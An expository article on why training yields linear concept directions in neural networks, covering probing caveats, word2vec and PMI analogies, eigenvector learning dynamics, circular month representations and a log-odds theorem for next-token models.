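# Why training would produce linear representations in neural networks

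## What a linear representation is and what needs explaining

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, which training tunes until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. As it turns an input into an output, the network computes long lists of numbers called activations. In many trained networks, a property that people can name corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. For example, when only the subject of a sentence changes from male to female, the activations shift in roughly the same direction whatever the sentence is about. Researchers call this a linear representation of gender. These directions arise from training on next-word prediction alone, without anyone designing them, and several research groups have tried to explain why.

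The general claim that networks store concepts this way is called the "linear representation hypothesis". The idea goes back at least to the word analogies of 2013, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" landed near "queen", but the phrase caught on much later. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted five papers that used the phrase up to the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025. In much of this literature, researchers assume the hypothesis to justify a linear method of reading or steering a model. Far fewer papers are about where the directions come from.

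### From text to probabilities

A neural network computes in layers. A typical layer multiplies the incoming list of numbers by a matrix of parameters, so that each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and then applies a simple non-linear function, such as replacing negative values with zero, to each sum. The activation at a layer is the list of *d* numbers at that point, which we can treat as a vector or a point in *d*-dimensional space. Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, and all later layers take their input from this stream.

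A language model predicts the next token, a word or a piece of a word. For a context *x* it computes a final vector λ(*x*), the embedding of the context, and it keeps a second vector γ(*y*), the unembedding, for every token *y* that could come next. The inner product of the two (multiply matching coordinates, then add) is the token's logit. The softmax exponentiates the logits and divides each by the total, which turns them into probabilities:

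P(*y* | *x*) = exp(λ(*x*)·γ(*y*)) / Σ exp(λ(*x*)·γ(*y*′)), with the sum running over all tokens *y*′.

Suppose there are only two dimensions and four possible next words, and the context "The ruler of the kingdom is the" has the embedding (0.5, 1.5).

| Next word | Unembedding | Logit | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (1, 1) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.70 |
| queen | (−1, 1) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.26 |
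| man | (1, −1) | −1 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| woman | (−1, −1) | −2 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

The exponentials add up to 10.61. Dividing each exponential by this total gives that word's probability, so the total cancels in the ratio of two words' probabilities. The logarithm of that ratio, called the log-odds, is therefore the difference between the two logits, which for "king" against "queen" is 2 − 1 = 1. Some explanations of linear representations rely almost entirely on the fact that log-odds are differences of logits.

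Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. In the toy model, the loss is 0.36 if the next word is "king" and 4.36 if it is "woman". Gradient descent computes how a tiny change in each parameter would change the loss, then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many times, and no step refers to gender or royalty.

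### Three meanings of "linear"

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) separated three claims that earlier work had made under one name. The toy model satisfies all three. First, its concept differences are parallel, since "king" minus "queen" and "man" minus "woman" are both (2, 0). Second, gender is linearly decodable, because the inner product of the embedding with (2, 0) gives the log-odds of the male word over the female one for both the royal pair and the common pair. Third, adding a vector controls the concept. Adding (−1, 0) to the embedding lowers the probability of "king" from 70 to 26 per cent and raises that of "queen" to 70, but the log-odds of "king" against "man" stay at 3, so the change in gender leaves royalty unaffected.

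For the last layer, Park and colleagues proved links between the three. For example, if all the word pairs of a concept differ along one direction, then the log-odds within each pair is a linear function of the embedding. The direction of that function is the same for every pair, and only a positive scale factor varies. A direction learned from labelled data has no such guarantee. If French text were disproportionately about men, a gender classifier could learn to rely partly on whether the text is French.

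Outside simple cases, the vector used to read a concept from the activations and the vector added to change it can also differ, as Yao, Li and Liu argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026). If we double the first coordinate of every activation and halve the weights that later act on it, the network's outputs stay the same. But a displacement of (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), while reading weights of (1, 1) must become (0.5, 1) to give the same answers, so two vectors that were identical now point in different directions. Yao and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is a family of claims, and that evidence for one does not automatically support another.

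The term "linear representation" can also describe how features are stored. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a representation linear if each feature has its own direction and the activation is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. A later layer may not be able to recover a feature by taking a weighted sum of the activation's entries, so *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats linear representation and linear accessibility as separate assumptions.

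### Measuring parallelism

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, work with objects that vary in shape and colour. They take the average activation for red squares minus the average for red circles, call the result *u*(red), do the same in blue, and compute the cosine similarity of the two:

parallelism = *u*(red)·*u*(blue) / (‖*u*(red)‖ ‖*u*(blue)‖)

A value of 1 means changing the shape moves the activations in the same direction for both colours, and 0 means the two directions are perpendicular. The measure comes from neuroscience, where *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) applied it to recordings from monkeys.

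Parallelism can fail even when decodability holds. Suppose a red circle is at (−1, −2) and a red square at (1, 2); a blue circle is at (−1, 2) and a blue square at (1, −2). A vertical line through the origin separates the circles from the squares, so shape is perfectly decodable. But *u*(red) is (2, 4) and *u*(blue) is (2, −4), which gives a parallelism of −0.6. A boundary based only on the red points, halfway between them and perpendicular to *u*(red), would misclassify both blue shapes. Adding *u*(red) to the blue circle gives (1, 6), which is far from the blue square.

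The vertical coordinate causes the problem because it depends on shape and colour jointly. It is high for red squares and blue circles and low for the other two. Yang and colleagues treat this mixed part as noise and the part that depends on shape alone as signal. If the two parts are perpendicular and have lengths *m* and *s* respectively, parallelism equals (*s*² − *m*²)/(*s*² + *m*²). In the drawing, *s* is 1 and *m* is 2, so parallelism is −0.6.

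They also derive how parallelism affects the accuracy of a concept detector in new circumstances. A shape detector built from red examples alone, then recentred on the blue ones, has an error rate on blue of approximately Φ(−α‖*u*(blue)‖/2σ), where α is the parallelism, σ the spread of the blue activations along the detector's direction and Φ the normal distribution function. If the two blue averages are four standard deviations apart, the error is about 2 per cent at α = 1, 16 per cent at α = 0.5 and 50 per cent at α = 0.

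Bernardi and colleagues saw the same gap in a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, which they trained to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even and whether it was larger than 4. Eight digits can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. A linear decoder on the second hidden layer recovered all 35 groupings almost perfectly, including the 33 that the network was not trained to report. Only the two groupings that the network was trained to report transferred to digits left out of the decoder's training, and they also had the highest parallelism.

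### Why a successful probe proves little

A linear probe is a linear classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations to test whether a concept can be read off with a weighted sum and a threshold. It is easy to read too much into a probe's success, because almost any set of points is separable in a space of many dimensions. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* (Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with four stimuli at random positions in the activity space of three neurons. A flat plane can split them by shape, by colour or in any other way, but a boundary that learned to separate the shapes of the red pair is useless for the blue pair.

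A linear probe with weights *w* fits *n* examples if *w* solves *n* equations, *w*·*h* = *label*, one for each activation *h*. These equations have *d* unknowns, where *d* is the number of dimensions in an activation. If *n* is no larger than *d* and the activations are linearly independent, a solution exists for every choice of labels, including random ones. Even with twice as many examples as dimensions, a linear boundary through the origin can typically produce half of all possible two-class labellings. This matters in practice because activations in current models have thousands of dimensions. *Before the Choice* (2026), a study of whether language models represent continuations they have yet to choose, fitted its original probe to 2,625 training examples in 5,376 dimensions and lists overfitting among its limitations.

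Testing a probe on held-out examples guards against the simplest problem, memorisation, because a probe that has memorised random labels cannot use them to predict new ones. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds a shuffled-label control, which refits the probe on permuted training labels while leaving the activations and test labels unchanged. If test accuracy stays as high after the shuffle, it did not depend on a link between the activations and the concept.

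A probe can still score well by memorising words that occur in both the training and test data. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word appears, and trained probes to predict it. On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe predicted parts of speech with 97.2 per cent accuracy and the random labels with 71.2 per cent. The difference, 26.0 points, is the probe's selectivity. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of only 4.5. Accuracy and selectivity can also rank layers differently. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on the first, at 96.6 per cent, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4.

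*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) has since applied the same measure to modern language models, and *Excess Separability* (2026) describes it as settled opinion that a probe's accuracy is meaningful only when compared with a declared control. A failed probe is weak evidence too, because the information may be present in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

### Formation and use

Even a well-controlled probe does not show whether the network uses what the probe found. Lee and colleagues therefore distinguish between forming a representation and using it. A linear representation has formed if some weights and a threshold predict the concept from the activation with an average error below a stated tolerance. The network uses it if altering the activation along that representation changes the output as a real change in the concept would. In the digit network, representations of the 33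 untrained groupings had formed by this definition, though the task did not require them.

Lee and colleagues ask that either kind of claim specify the model, layer, feature and dataset. Without these details, the hypothesis is close to unfalsifiable. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, but a defender of the hypothesis can always reply that it was never meant to cover weekdays. Studies can also use the same label for different concepts. For gender, Park and colleagues studied word pairs such as "king" and "queen", whereas a team at Anthropic looked at gender bias in sentences about nurses, and a result about one is little evidence about the other.

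### What an explanation has to account for

High probe accuracy may therefore need no special explanation. We do need to explain why training aligns a concept's differences across contexts and produces vectors that control the output, since activations at random positions would do neither. A good explanation derives both results from the data, the objective, the training algorithm or the architecture. It must also predict which concepts are represented this way, since the days of the week are represented differently, and in which layers, since the existing proofs about the softmax cover only the last layer while experiments often find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network. Lee and colleagues list both questions as open problems. Finally, a good explanation should predict that some change to the text, the loss, the optimiser or the later layers would make the directions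 disappear. Otherwise, experiments could not distinguish it from its rivals.

Researchers have proposed five explanations for linear representations. The statistical explanation is that counts of which words occur together already contain near-constant differences between related pairs, so vectors that fit those counts contain them too. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) sets out two more. The first, based on the softmax, is that a model with the same log-odds for a concept in every relevant context must place that concept's differences along one direction. The second is the implicit bias of gradient descent, its tendency to pick a particular kind of solution among many that fit equally well, which on their analysis turns a concept's separate differences towards a common direction. Elhage and colleagues point to linear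 readers, later parts of the network that begin by multiplying the activation by a matrix and so can select a concept in a single step if it lies along a direction. They also propose superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions, with tolerable interference as long as few features are active at once.

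## Word vectors and the statistics of words that occur together

Tomas Mikolov and colleagues obtained the "king" and "queen" analogy of 2013 with word2vec, a program that reads a large body of text and gives each word a vector of a few hundred numbers. The analogy is an early case of parallelism, because it works only if "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". Word2vec's training objective does not involve analogies, but the team tested its vectors on 19,544 analogy questions, ranging from capital cities to plurals and verb forms.

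Word vectors are a good place to start looking for an explanation because they are learned only from how often each pair of words appears close together. If concept directions show up in word vectors, they cannot depend on attention, many layers or anything else particular to modern language models.

### What word2vec fits

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

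PMI(*x*, *y*) = log [ *p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*)) ]

A pair of words that occurs together ten times as often as expected by chance has a PMI of log 10, or 2.30. The PMI is 0 if the pair occurs together exactly as often as expected by chance, and negative if it occurs together less often.

The standard version of word2vec keeps two vectors per word, *w* for when the word is the target and *c* for when it is a neighbour, or context word. Training takes real pairs from the text and adds *k* fake pairs for each, with the neighbour drawn at random (this is "negative sampling"). It raises the inner product *w*·*c* for real pairs and lowers it for fake ones. If *s* is the inner product for one particular pair of words, that pair contributes

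*p*(*w*, *c*) log σ(*s*) + *k* *p*(*w*) *p*(*c*) log σ(−*s*), with σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)),

to the quantity that training maximises. Setting the derivative to zero gives e^*s* = *p*(*w*, *c*)/(*k* *p*(*w*) *p*(*c*)), so the best value of *s* is PMI(*w*, *c*) − log *k*. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg proved this in 2014. It means that word2vec is implicitly factorising a matrix: it looks for two sets of vectors whose inner products reproduce a large table of PMI values, with log *k* subtracted from every entry.

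### From equal ratios to equal differences

GloVe, a rival method that Jeffrey Pennington and colleagues released in 2014, came with a conjecture about when analogies work. "King" is to "queen" as "man" is to "woman", they proposed, if for every context word

*p*(context | king) / *p*(context | queen) = *p*(context | man) / *p*(context | woman).

*Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) proves the conjecture for word2vec vectors that reproduce the PMI table exactly. The proof is short enough to follow with an example. The example table gives invented probabilities that a word near "king", "queen", "man" or "woman" is "he", "she" or "throne".

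| Context word | In all text | Near "king" | Near "queen" | Near "man" | Near "woman" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
| she | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.008 | 0.032 |
| throne | 0.0006 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

"He" is four times as common near "king" as near "queen", and four times as common near "man" as near "woman". For "she" both ratios are a quarter, and for "throne" both are 1. The PMI of "king" and "he" is log(0.04/0.02), and that of "queen" and "he" is log(0.01/0.02). When we subtract, the overall frequency of "he" cancels and leaves log 4, or 1.39, which is the logarithm of the ratio. By Levy and Goldberg's result, this is also the inner product of the context vector for "he" with the difference "king" − "queen", because log *k* cancels too. The same calculation for "man" and "woman" gives 1.39 again. So for every context vector *c*,

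*c* · [(king − queen) − (man − woman)] = 0.

The two differences are equal if the context vectors span the space, because then only the zero vector has a zero inner product with all of them. Otherwise, the two could still differ by a vector orthogonal to every context vector.

If *k* = 1 and the context vectors are (1, 0) for "he", (−1, 0) for "she" and (0, 1) for "throne", then "king" is (0.69, 2.30), "queen" (−0.69, 2.30), "man" (0.92, −1.10) and "woman" (−0.47, −1.10). Both differences are (1.39, 0), and "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is exactly "queen". The proof uses the same step as the softmax argument, which turns a ratio of probabilities into a difference of inner products. The softmax argument also extends from single neighbours to whole contexts.

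### Three accounts of why the ratios match

The proof does not explain why real text would have matching ratios. It also relies on the false assumption that a few hundred dimensions can reproduce a table with tens of thousands of rows. Several groups have tried to fill these gaps, each by adding an assumption.

Sanjeev Arora and colleagues (2016) modeled text as generated by a "discourse" vector that drifts slowly in a random walk. At each step, the text is more likely to contain words whose vectors point in a similar direction to the discourse vector. If the word vectors are spread evenly in all directions, the inner product of two words' vectors approximates the words' PMI, and small departures from the ratio rule have little effect. However, David Mimno and Laure Thompson found in 2017 that real word2vec vectors are not evenly spread.

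Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, start from paraphrases. Suppose that "man" and "royal" together predict the same neighbours as "king", and that "woman" and "royal" together predict the same neighbours as "queen". Then the vector for "king" is roughly the sum of the vectors for "man" and "royal", and the vector for "queen" is roughly the sum of those for "woman" and "royal". Subtracting one sum from the other cancels "royal", so "king" minus "queen" is roughly "man" minus "woman". Their proof includes explicit error terms for cases where this fails. An earlier paraphrase model, by Alex Gittens and colleagues, required all words to be equally frequent, which is far from true of any language. Ethayarajh and colleagues object that the 2019 version still lacks systematic evidence that such paraphrases hold in practice.

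Ethayarajh and colleagues treat an analogy as a parallelogram, so its opposite sides must be equal in length. They show that the squared distance between two word vectors decreases linearly with PMI(*x*, *y*) + log *p*(*x*, *y*), which they call the co-occurrence shifted PMI, or csPMI. An analogy over many word pairs therefore requires every pair to have the same csPMI. For any two pairs, the other two sides of the parallelogram must also have equal csPMI, and the four word vectors must lie in one plane. The theorem assumes nothing about random walks or word frequencies, but it requires an exact factorisation, context vectors that are scaled copies of the word vectors, and words that all appear near themselves at the same rate. On Wikipedia, the correlation between csPMI and distance had a magnitude of 0.50, where the exact theory would give 1.

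Their theory also predicts which analogies should fail. Relations whose pairs vary more in csPMI should give worse results, and across 14 relations the correlation between variance and accuracy was −0.70. A selection:

| Relation | Median count of the pair | Variance of csPMI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| common countries and capitals | 3,436.5 | 0.35 | 95% |
| family (including king and queen) | 1,855 | 2.90 | 84% |
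| past tense | 444 | 1.02 | 65% |
| comparatives | 194 | 1.16 | 87% |
| opposites | 49 | 3.00 | 55% |
| countries and currencies | 19 | 4.01 | 9% |

Rare pairs do badly partly because word2vec reproduces their PMI less accurately. Frequency is not the only factor, since comparatives score higher than the past tense with fewer than half the occurrences. Words with several meanings also cause trouble because each word's counts mix all of its meanings, even when the analogy makes sense to a person, as in "open" is to "closed" as "high" is to "low".

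Scores on the original test set were also misleadingly high. Lee and colleagues point out that GloVe scored 75 per cent on it but under 30 per cent on BATS, a larger set that Anna Gladkova and colleagues introduced in 2016. The standard scoring is also lenient. It excludes the three words in the question from the possible answers and takes the nearest remaining word, so a distorted parallelogram can still count as correct. A theory of word vectors therefore has to explain why some relations have a direction and many others do not.

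### Attributes that act independently

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) derives the matching ratios from a model of the words. Each word is a list of two-valued attributes, such as male or female and royal or common. Each attribute independently multiplies the chance that two words occur together by its own factor. In the simplest version, the factor is 1 + *s* if the words share the attribute's value and 1 − *s* if they do not. With *s* = 0.5 for gender and 0.8 for royalty, we get the following:

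| Pair | What the words share | Co-occurrence relative to chance | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| king, king | gender and royalty | 1.5 × 1.8 = 2.7 | 0.99 |
| king, queen | royalty | 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9 | −0.11 |
| king, man | gender | 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 | −1.20 |
| king, woman | neither | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | −2.30 |

In the PMI column, a shared gender adds 1.10 whether or not the words also share royalty, because the logarithm turns a product of factors into a sum with one term per attribute. Vectors with one coordinate per attribute can reproduce this sum, apart from a constant, and every analogy holds exactly in those vectors. In the column without the logarithm, a shared gender adds 1.8 when the words also share royalty and 0.2 when they don't, so the effects of gender and royalty don't simply add.

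The model also covers vectors with too few dimensions to reproduce the whole table. An eigenvector of a word-by-word table assigns one number to each word. If we replace each word's number with a weighted sum of all the numbers, using that word's row as the weights, every number is multiplied by the same constant, called the eigenvalue. With only *K* dimensions, the least-squares solution uses the *K* eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues as coordinates.

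For the four words above, the table without the logarithm has a constant pattern with eigenvalue 4, a royalty pattern with 3.2, a gender pattern with 2 and a mixed pattern with 1.6. The mixed pattern is high for "king" and "woman" and low for "queen" and "man", just as the troublesome coordinate in the shape-and-colour example was high for red squares and blue circles. The parallelism of gender is (2 − 1.6)/(2 + 1.6), or 0.11, if the vectors keep all four patterns, and 1 if they drop the mixed one. In the PMI table the mixed pattern has an eigenvalue of zero, so extra dimensions do not reduce the parallelism.

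Korchinski and colleagues found the same pattern in data from Wikipedia. They built vectors for 10,000 words and scored them on Mikolov's questions. Vectors from the logarithmic table scored higher than those from the plain one and stayed accurate in high dimensions. The eigenvalues also varied widely, whereas they would all be equal if the vectors were evenly distributed, as Arora and colleagues assumed.

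The model can also explain a puzzling result from 2020. Hsiao-Yu Chiang and colleagues deleted every sentence containing both words of a pair such as "king" and "queen", and the analogy still held. In the model, eight attributes give 256 possible words and a table with 65,536 entries. Only 256 of those entries are for two words that differ just in gender. Deleting them changes the table by an amount of order 16, while the important eigenvalues are of order 256, and the gap widens as attributes are added. The positions of "king" and "queen" depend mostly on how they occur with thousands of other words. When Korchinski and colleagues removed such pairs from the Wikipedia table, accuracy barely fell.

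Real vocabularies do not contain a word for every combination of attributes. A test of the model with twelve attributes therefore used only a random 15 per cent of the words, which removed more than 97 per cent of the table, and added noise. The analogies still worked well once the vectors had at least twelve dimensions. The model's most important assumption is that attributes are independent. It does not account for attributes that form a hierarchy or words with several meanings, such as "bank", which violate this assumption.

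### Which patterns training learns

A least-squares fit to a table is not the same thing as word2vec, which runs gradient descent on its own loss. The difference is large. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, trained 200-dimensional vectors for 10,000 words on two billion tokens of Wikipedia. Word2vec answered 68.0 per cent of the analogy questions correctly, while a least-squares fit to the PMI table managed 8.4 per cent. The PMI of two words that never meet is minus infinity, so the fit spends its effort on pairs that hardly ever occur. (Korchinski and colleagues avoided this problem by adding 0.01 before taking the logarithm.)

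Karkada and colleagues replaced word2vec's loss with an approximation that is accurate when the vectors are short. They also gave each word a single vector and weighted all pairs of words equally. Training then amounts to fitting a different table, with entries

*M*(*x*, *y*) = [*p*(*x*, *y*) − *p*(*x*)*p*(*y*)] / ½[*p*(*x*, *y*) + *p*(*x*)*p*(*y*)].

For a pair that occurs at one and a half times the chance rate, the entry in the new table is 0.40 and the PMI is 0.41. For a pair that never occurs, the entry is −2, while the PMI is minus infinity. Vectors trained with the approximate loss scored 65.1 per cent, and a direct least-squares fit to the new table scored 66.3 per cent, both close to word2vec's score.

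These simplifications let them solve for the whole course of training. Starting from very small random vectors, gradient descent learns the eigenvectors of the table one after another. The strength of each eigenvector rises along an S-shaped curve to its eigenvalue λ in a time of about (1/λ) ln(λ/*s*²), where *s*² is its initial strength. If *s*² is 0.0001, an eigenvector with an eigenvalue of 10 takes about 1.2 units of time to learn, and one with an eigenvalue of 1 takes about 9.2. A model with few dimensions ends up with the same eigenvectors as a large model whose training is stopped early.

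The first three patterns learned from Wikipedia corresponded to biography, government and geography. No single pattern corresponded to gender or verb tense. The difference vectors between paired words in such a relation were mostly combinations of a few leading patterns, some of them plainly related to the concept. For instance, the vector between past tenses and participles included patterns related to history and change over time. Across the roughly 30 word pairs in a relation, the differences looked like one shared vector plus random noise. As training added patterns, the shared part first grew relative to the noise and later shrank relative to it.

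Accuracy can stay high despite this late decline. With more dimensions the words lie further apart, so "Tokyo" may remain the nearest word to "Japan" plus "Paris" minus "France" even as the error of the sum increases. Measuring parallelism directly therefore gives stronger evidence of a consistent direction than a high analogy score does.

### Why the months form a circle

Unlike gender, which has two values, the time of year has no ends and no natural opposites. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out what vectors the same kind of training produces for such concepts. They started from their finding that in Wikipedia, how often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends almost entirely on the interval between them. January and March, for example, are about as closely linked as June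 and August.

For example, suppose the table's entry for a pair of seasons is 1 if they are the same, 0.4 if they are neighbours and 0 if they are opposite. With the seasons in the order winter, spring, summer, autumn, the patterns (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) are both eigenvectors with eigenvalue 1. The alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) has an eigenvalue of only 0.2. The constant pattern has an eigenvalue of 1.8, but it shifts all four words equally and so does not affect their arrangement. If we use the two patterns with eigenvalue 1 as coordinates, winter is at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1), up to a common scale. These are four equally spaced points on a circle.

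With twelve months, or any number of evenly spaced points on a cycle, the eigenvectors are waves. The table gives equal weight to the months at a distance *a* on either side, and cos(θ + *a*) + cos(θ − *a*) = 2 cos *a* cos θ, so multiplying a wave by the table only rescales it. If the link between months weakens with distance, the slowest wave, which completes one cycle a year, has the largest eigenvalue. Its sine and cosine versions have equal eigenvalues, and using them as coordinates places the months on a circle.

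The formula for the remaining waves assumes that the link decays exponentially, which fitted the Wikipedia counts well. On a scale where the year has length 2 and the decay has length σ, the wave that goes round *n* times has a size proportional to

*a*ₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²*n*²)).

For σ = 1, the first three sizes are 0.43, 0.22 and 0.15. The circle therefore dominates, and the twice-yearly wave bends it into a saddle, which other researchers had already seen in language models. The predicted shapes closely matched those measured in word vectors trained on Wikipedia. The theory predicted the overall size of the waves less accurately, because its simplest form assumes that the table has no negative eigenvalues, and the real table has many.

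On such a circle, "one month later" has no concept direction. The step from January to February is perpendicular to the step from April to May and opposite to the step from July to August, so the parallelism between steps ranges from 1 to −1.

### Years and latitudes

Years do not wrap around, so their range has ends, which change the wavelengths that fit. The eigenvectors are still waves, or waves shifted by a constant. The first coordinate broadly increases from early years to late ones, and the second separates the middle of the range from both ends. Plotted together, they form an open curve like a horseshoe, and shorter waves add ripples to it. The vectors for the years 1700 to 2020 followed the predicted curve, with kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles on those wars that how often two years from those periods occur together depends on more than the interval between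 them.

A linear probe can nevertheless recover the date from this curve. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported in 2024 that weighted sums of a language model's activations give the year of an event, or the latitude and longitude of a place. Karkada and colleagues' explanation is that a sum of waves can approximate a straight line. A probe that uses the *r* leading coordinates can add up the slow waves in the right proportions, and its error comes only from the missing fast waves. They proved that for evenly spaced points on a cycle, the squared error shrinks at least as fast as 1/*r* in one dimension and 1/√*r* in two. Halving this bound takes about twice as many coordinates for a timeline and four times as many for a map.

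They tested this on the years from 1900 to 2020, fitting the probe to 60 years and testing it on 60 others. The training error fell at the predicted rate. At 60 coordinates, where the probe has as many weights as examples, the training error fell to zero and the test error rose sharply. This kind of overfitting makes raw probe scores hard to interpret.

The proof does not cover places on a real map, which are unevenly spaced, so the paper computes the eigenvectors numerically for the 48 contiguous US states. It assumes that the link between two states depends only on the distance between their centres. The leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the map, so a few of them are enough to recover latitude. Similar patterns appear in word vectors and in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, apart from one Gemma pattern that only picks out states whose names take two tokens. A linear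 probe can therefore recover latitude even though the states' vectors lie on a curved sheet, so its success does not show that moving north shifts the vector in one fixed direction.

### Removing the months' own statistics

Karkada and colleagues tested the explanation by removing the regularity to see whether the circle would disappear. They describe the test as removing all sentences in which two months occur together, but they actually edited the table, setting every entry for a pair of months to its chance level. The circle survived, with the months in the right order, in 1,000-dimensional vectors for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The inner products between the months' vectors came close to the statistics they had erased.

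The paper reconciles this result with the theory by tracing the circle to other words. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. If the time of year influences many words in this way, the yearly wave extends across the whole vocabulary and its eigenvalue grows with the number of seasonal words. Erasing 144 of the 625 million entries therefore changes it little. The explanation also implies that the vectors must have far fewer dimensions than there are words, because vectors with enough dimensions to reproduce the edited table exactly would reproduce the erasures too.

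A further test of this used vectors built from a tiny table containing only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with the links between months erased. The months still came out in order, but the order was lost when the number words from "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words. The error fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of seasonal words. This supports a broader version of the claim, that the geometry of a concept depends on every word the concept affects.

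### Circles in language models

Joshua Engels and colleagues found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in the middle layers of two language models, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. Lee and colleagues list these circles among the counterexamples to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that every feature is a single direction. Word statistics can explain the circles as well as the directions. The same kind of co-occurrence table produces parallel differences between word vectors when a concept has two values that act independently of everything else, and a loop when the concept is a cycle, so one can predict the shape from the text before training a model. Karkada and colleagues also combined the two cases in a single model, in which each word had a season and several two-valued attributes, and found that the circle and the attribute directions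 occupy perpendicular parts of the space.

The evidence for language models is less direct than the evidence for word vectors. Activations in Gemma 2 2B showed the predicted circle for months and the predicted curve for years, but the experiments did not include retraining Gemma on altered text, so they show only that the shapes match the prediction. Gemma also uses context in a way that a table of word pairs cannot account for. The word "May" sits off the circle in word vectors because it is also a verb, and it does the same in Gemma when the prompt is only that word. When the prompt begins "The month of the year is", May gradually moves into position between April and June across Gemma's layers.

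## A next-token model over hidden concepts

A table of word pairs can't represent a whole sentence, but a language model predicts each token from all the text before it. Jiang and colleagues extend the argument from matching ratios to this setting with a simple model of how text is generated. In this model, a list of hidden yes-or-no concepts determines the next token. The context reveals some of these concepts, and the rest are random.

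### Concepts behind the next word

Jiang and colleagues give the example of the context "The ruler of a kingdom is a", which involves three concepts. The context determines the first two, which they call its core concepts, but not the third, gender. The next word is therefore "king" for one value of gender and "queen" for the other.

In general there are *m* binary concepts, and each of the 2^*m* combinations has its own token, so the token determines the value of every concept. A context affects the next token only through its core concepts. It can fix each concept at yes or no, or leave it open, which gives 3^*m* kinds of context.

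With only royalty and gender there are four words and nine kinds of context. Suppose that the next word is royal 20 per cent of the time and male 60 per cent of the time, and that the two concepts are independent. Four of the nine kinds then look like this:

| Context | Core concept | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The person in the portrait is a" | none | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
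| "The ruler of a kingdom is a" | royal | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| "The commoner in the portrait is a" | common | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| "The boy grew up to be a" | male | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |

We get every other row from the first by deleting the words that the context rules out and dividing the remaining probabilities by their total. Dividing two numbers by the same total doesn't change their ratio, so "king" is 1.5 times as likely as "queen" in every context that allows both. In this model, then, the odds within a pair of words never depend on the context, and much of what follows relies on that property.

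### From log-odds to difference vectors

The language model has to reproduce these probabilities with a softmax. It has one embedding λ(*x*) for each kind of context and one unembedding γ(*y*) for each token. Since log-odds under a softmax are differences of logits,

log [P(king | *x*) / P(queen | *x*)] = λ(*x*)·γ(king) − λ(*x*)·γ(queen) = λ(*x*)·[γ(king) − γ(queen)]

The log-odds between two tokens are therefore the inner product of the context's embedding with the difference of the tokens' unembeddings. If the model has learned that "king" is 1.5 times as likely as "queen" after "The ruler of a kingdom is a", this inner product must be log 1.5, or 0.41. Each further context that allows both words adds a constraint on the same difference vector.

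### The log-odds theorem

A context is gender-open if it does not settle gender. The theorem assumes that, for every word pair in every gender-open context, the model's log-odds of the male word over the female one equal α, the overall log-odds of male over female. Under this assumption, the difference vectors of all the pairs are parallel after projection onto the span of the embeddings of gender-open contexts. The span is the set of all weighted sums of those embeddings, and projecting a vector onto it keeps only the part of the vector that lies inside it.

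The proof takes the king–queen difference and subtracts the man–woman difference. For every gender-open context *x*,

λ(*x*)·{[γ(king) − γ(queen)] − [γ(man) − γ(woman)]} = α − α = 0.

The vector in braces has a zero inner product with each gender-open embedding, and so with every weighted sum of them. Its projection onto their span is therefore zero, so the two differences have the same projection. Ethayarajh and colleagues' proof for word2vec used the same step, but with single neighbouring words instead of whole contexts.

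The argument proves that the projected differences are equal as well as parallel, which is slightly stronger than the theorem. However, if male and female are equally likely overall, α is 0 and all the projections are zero vectors, so the theorem gives no gender direction.

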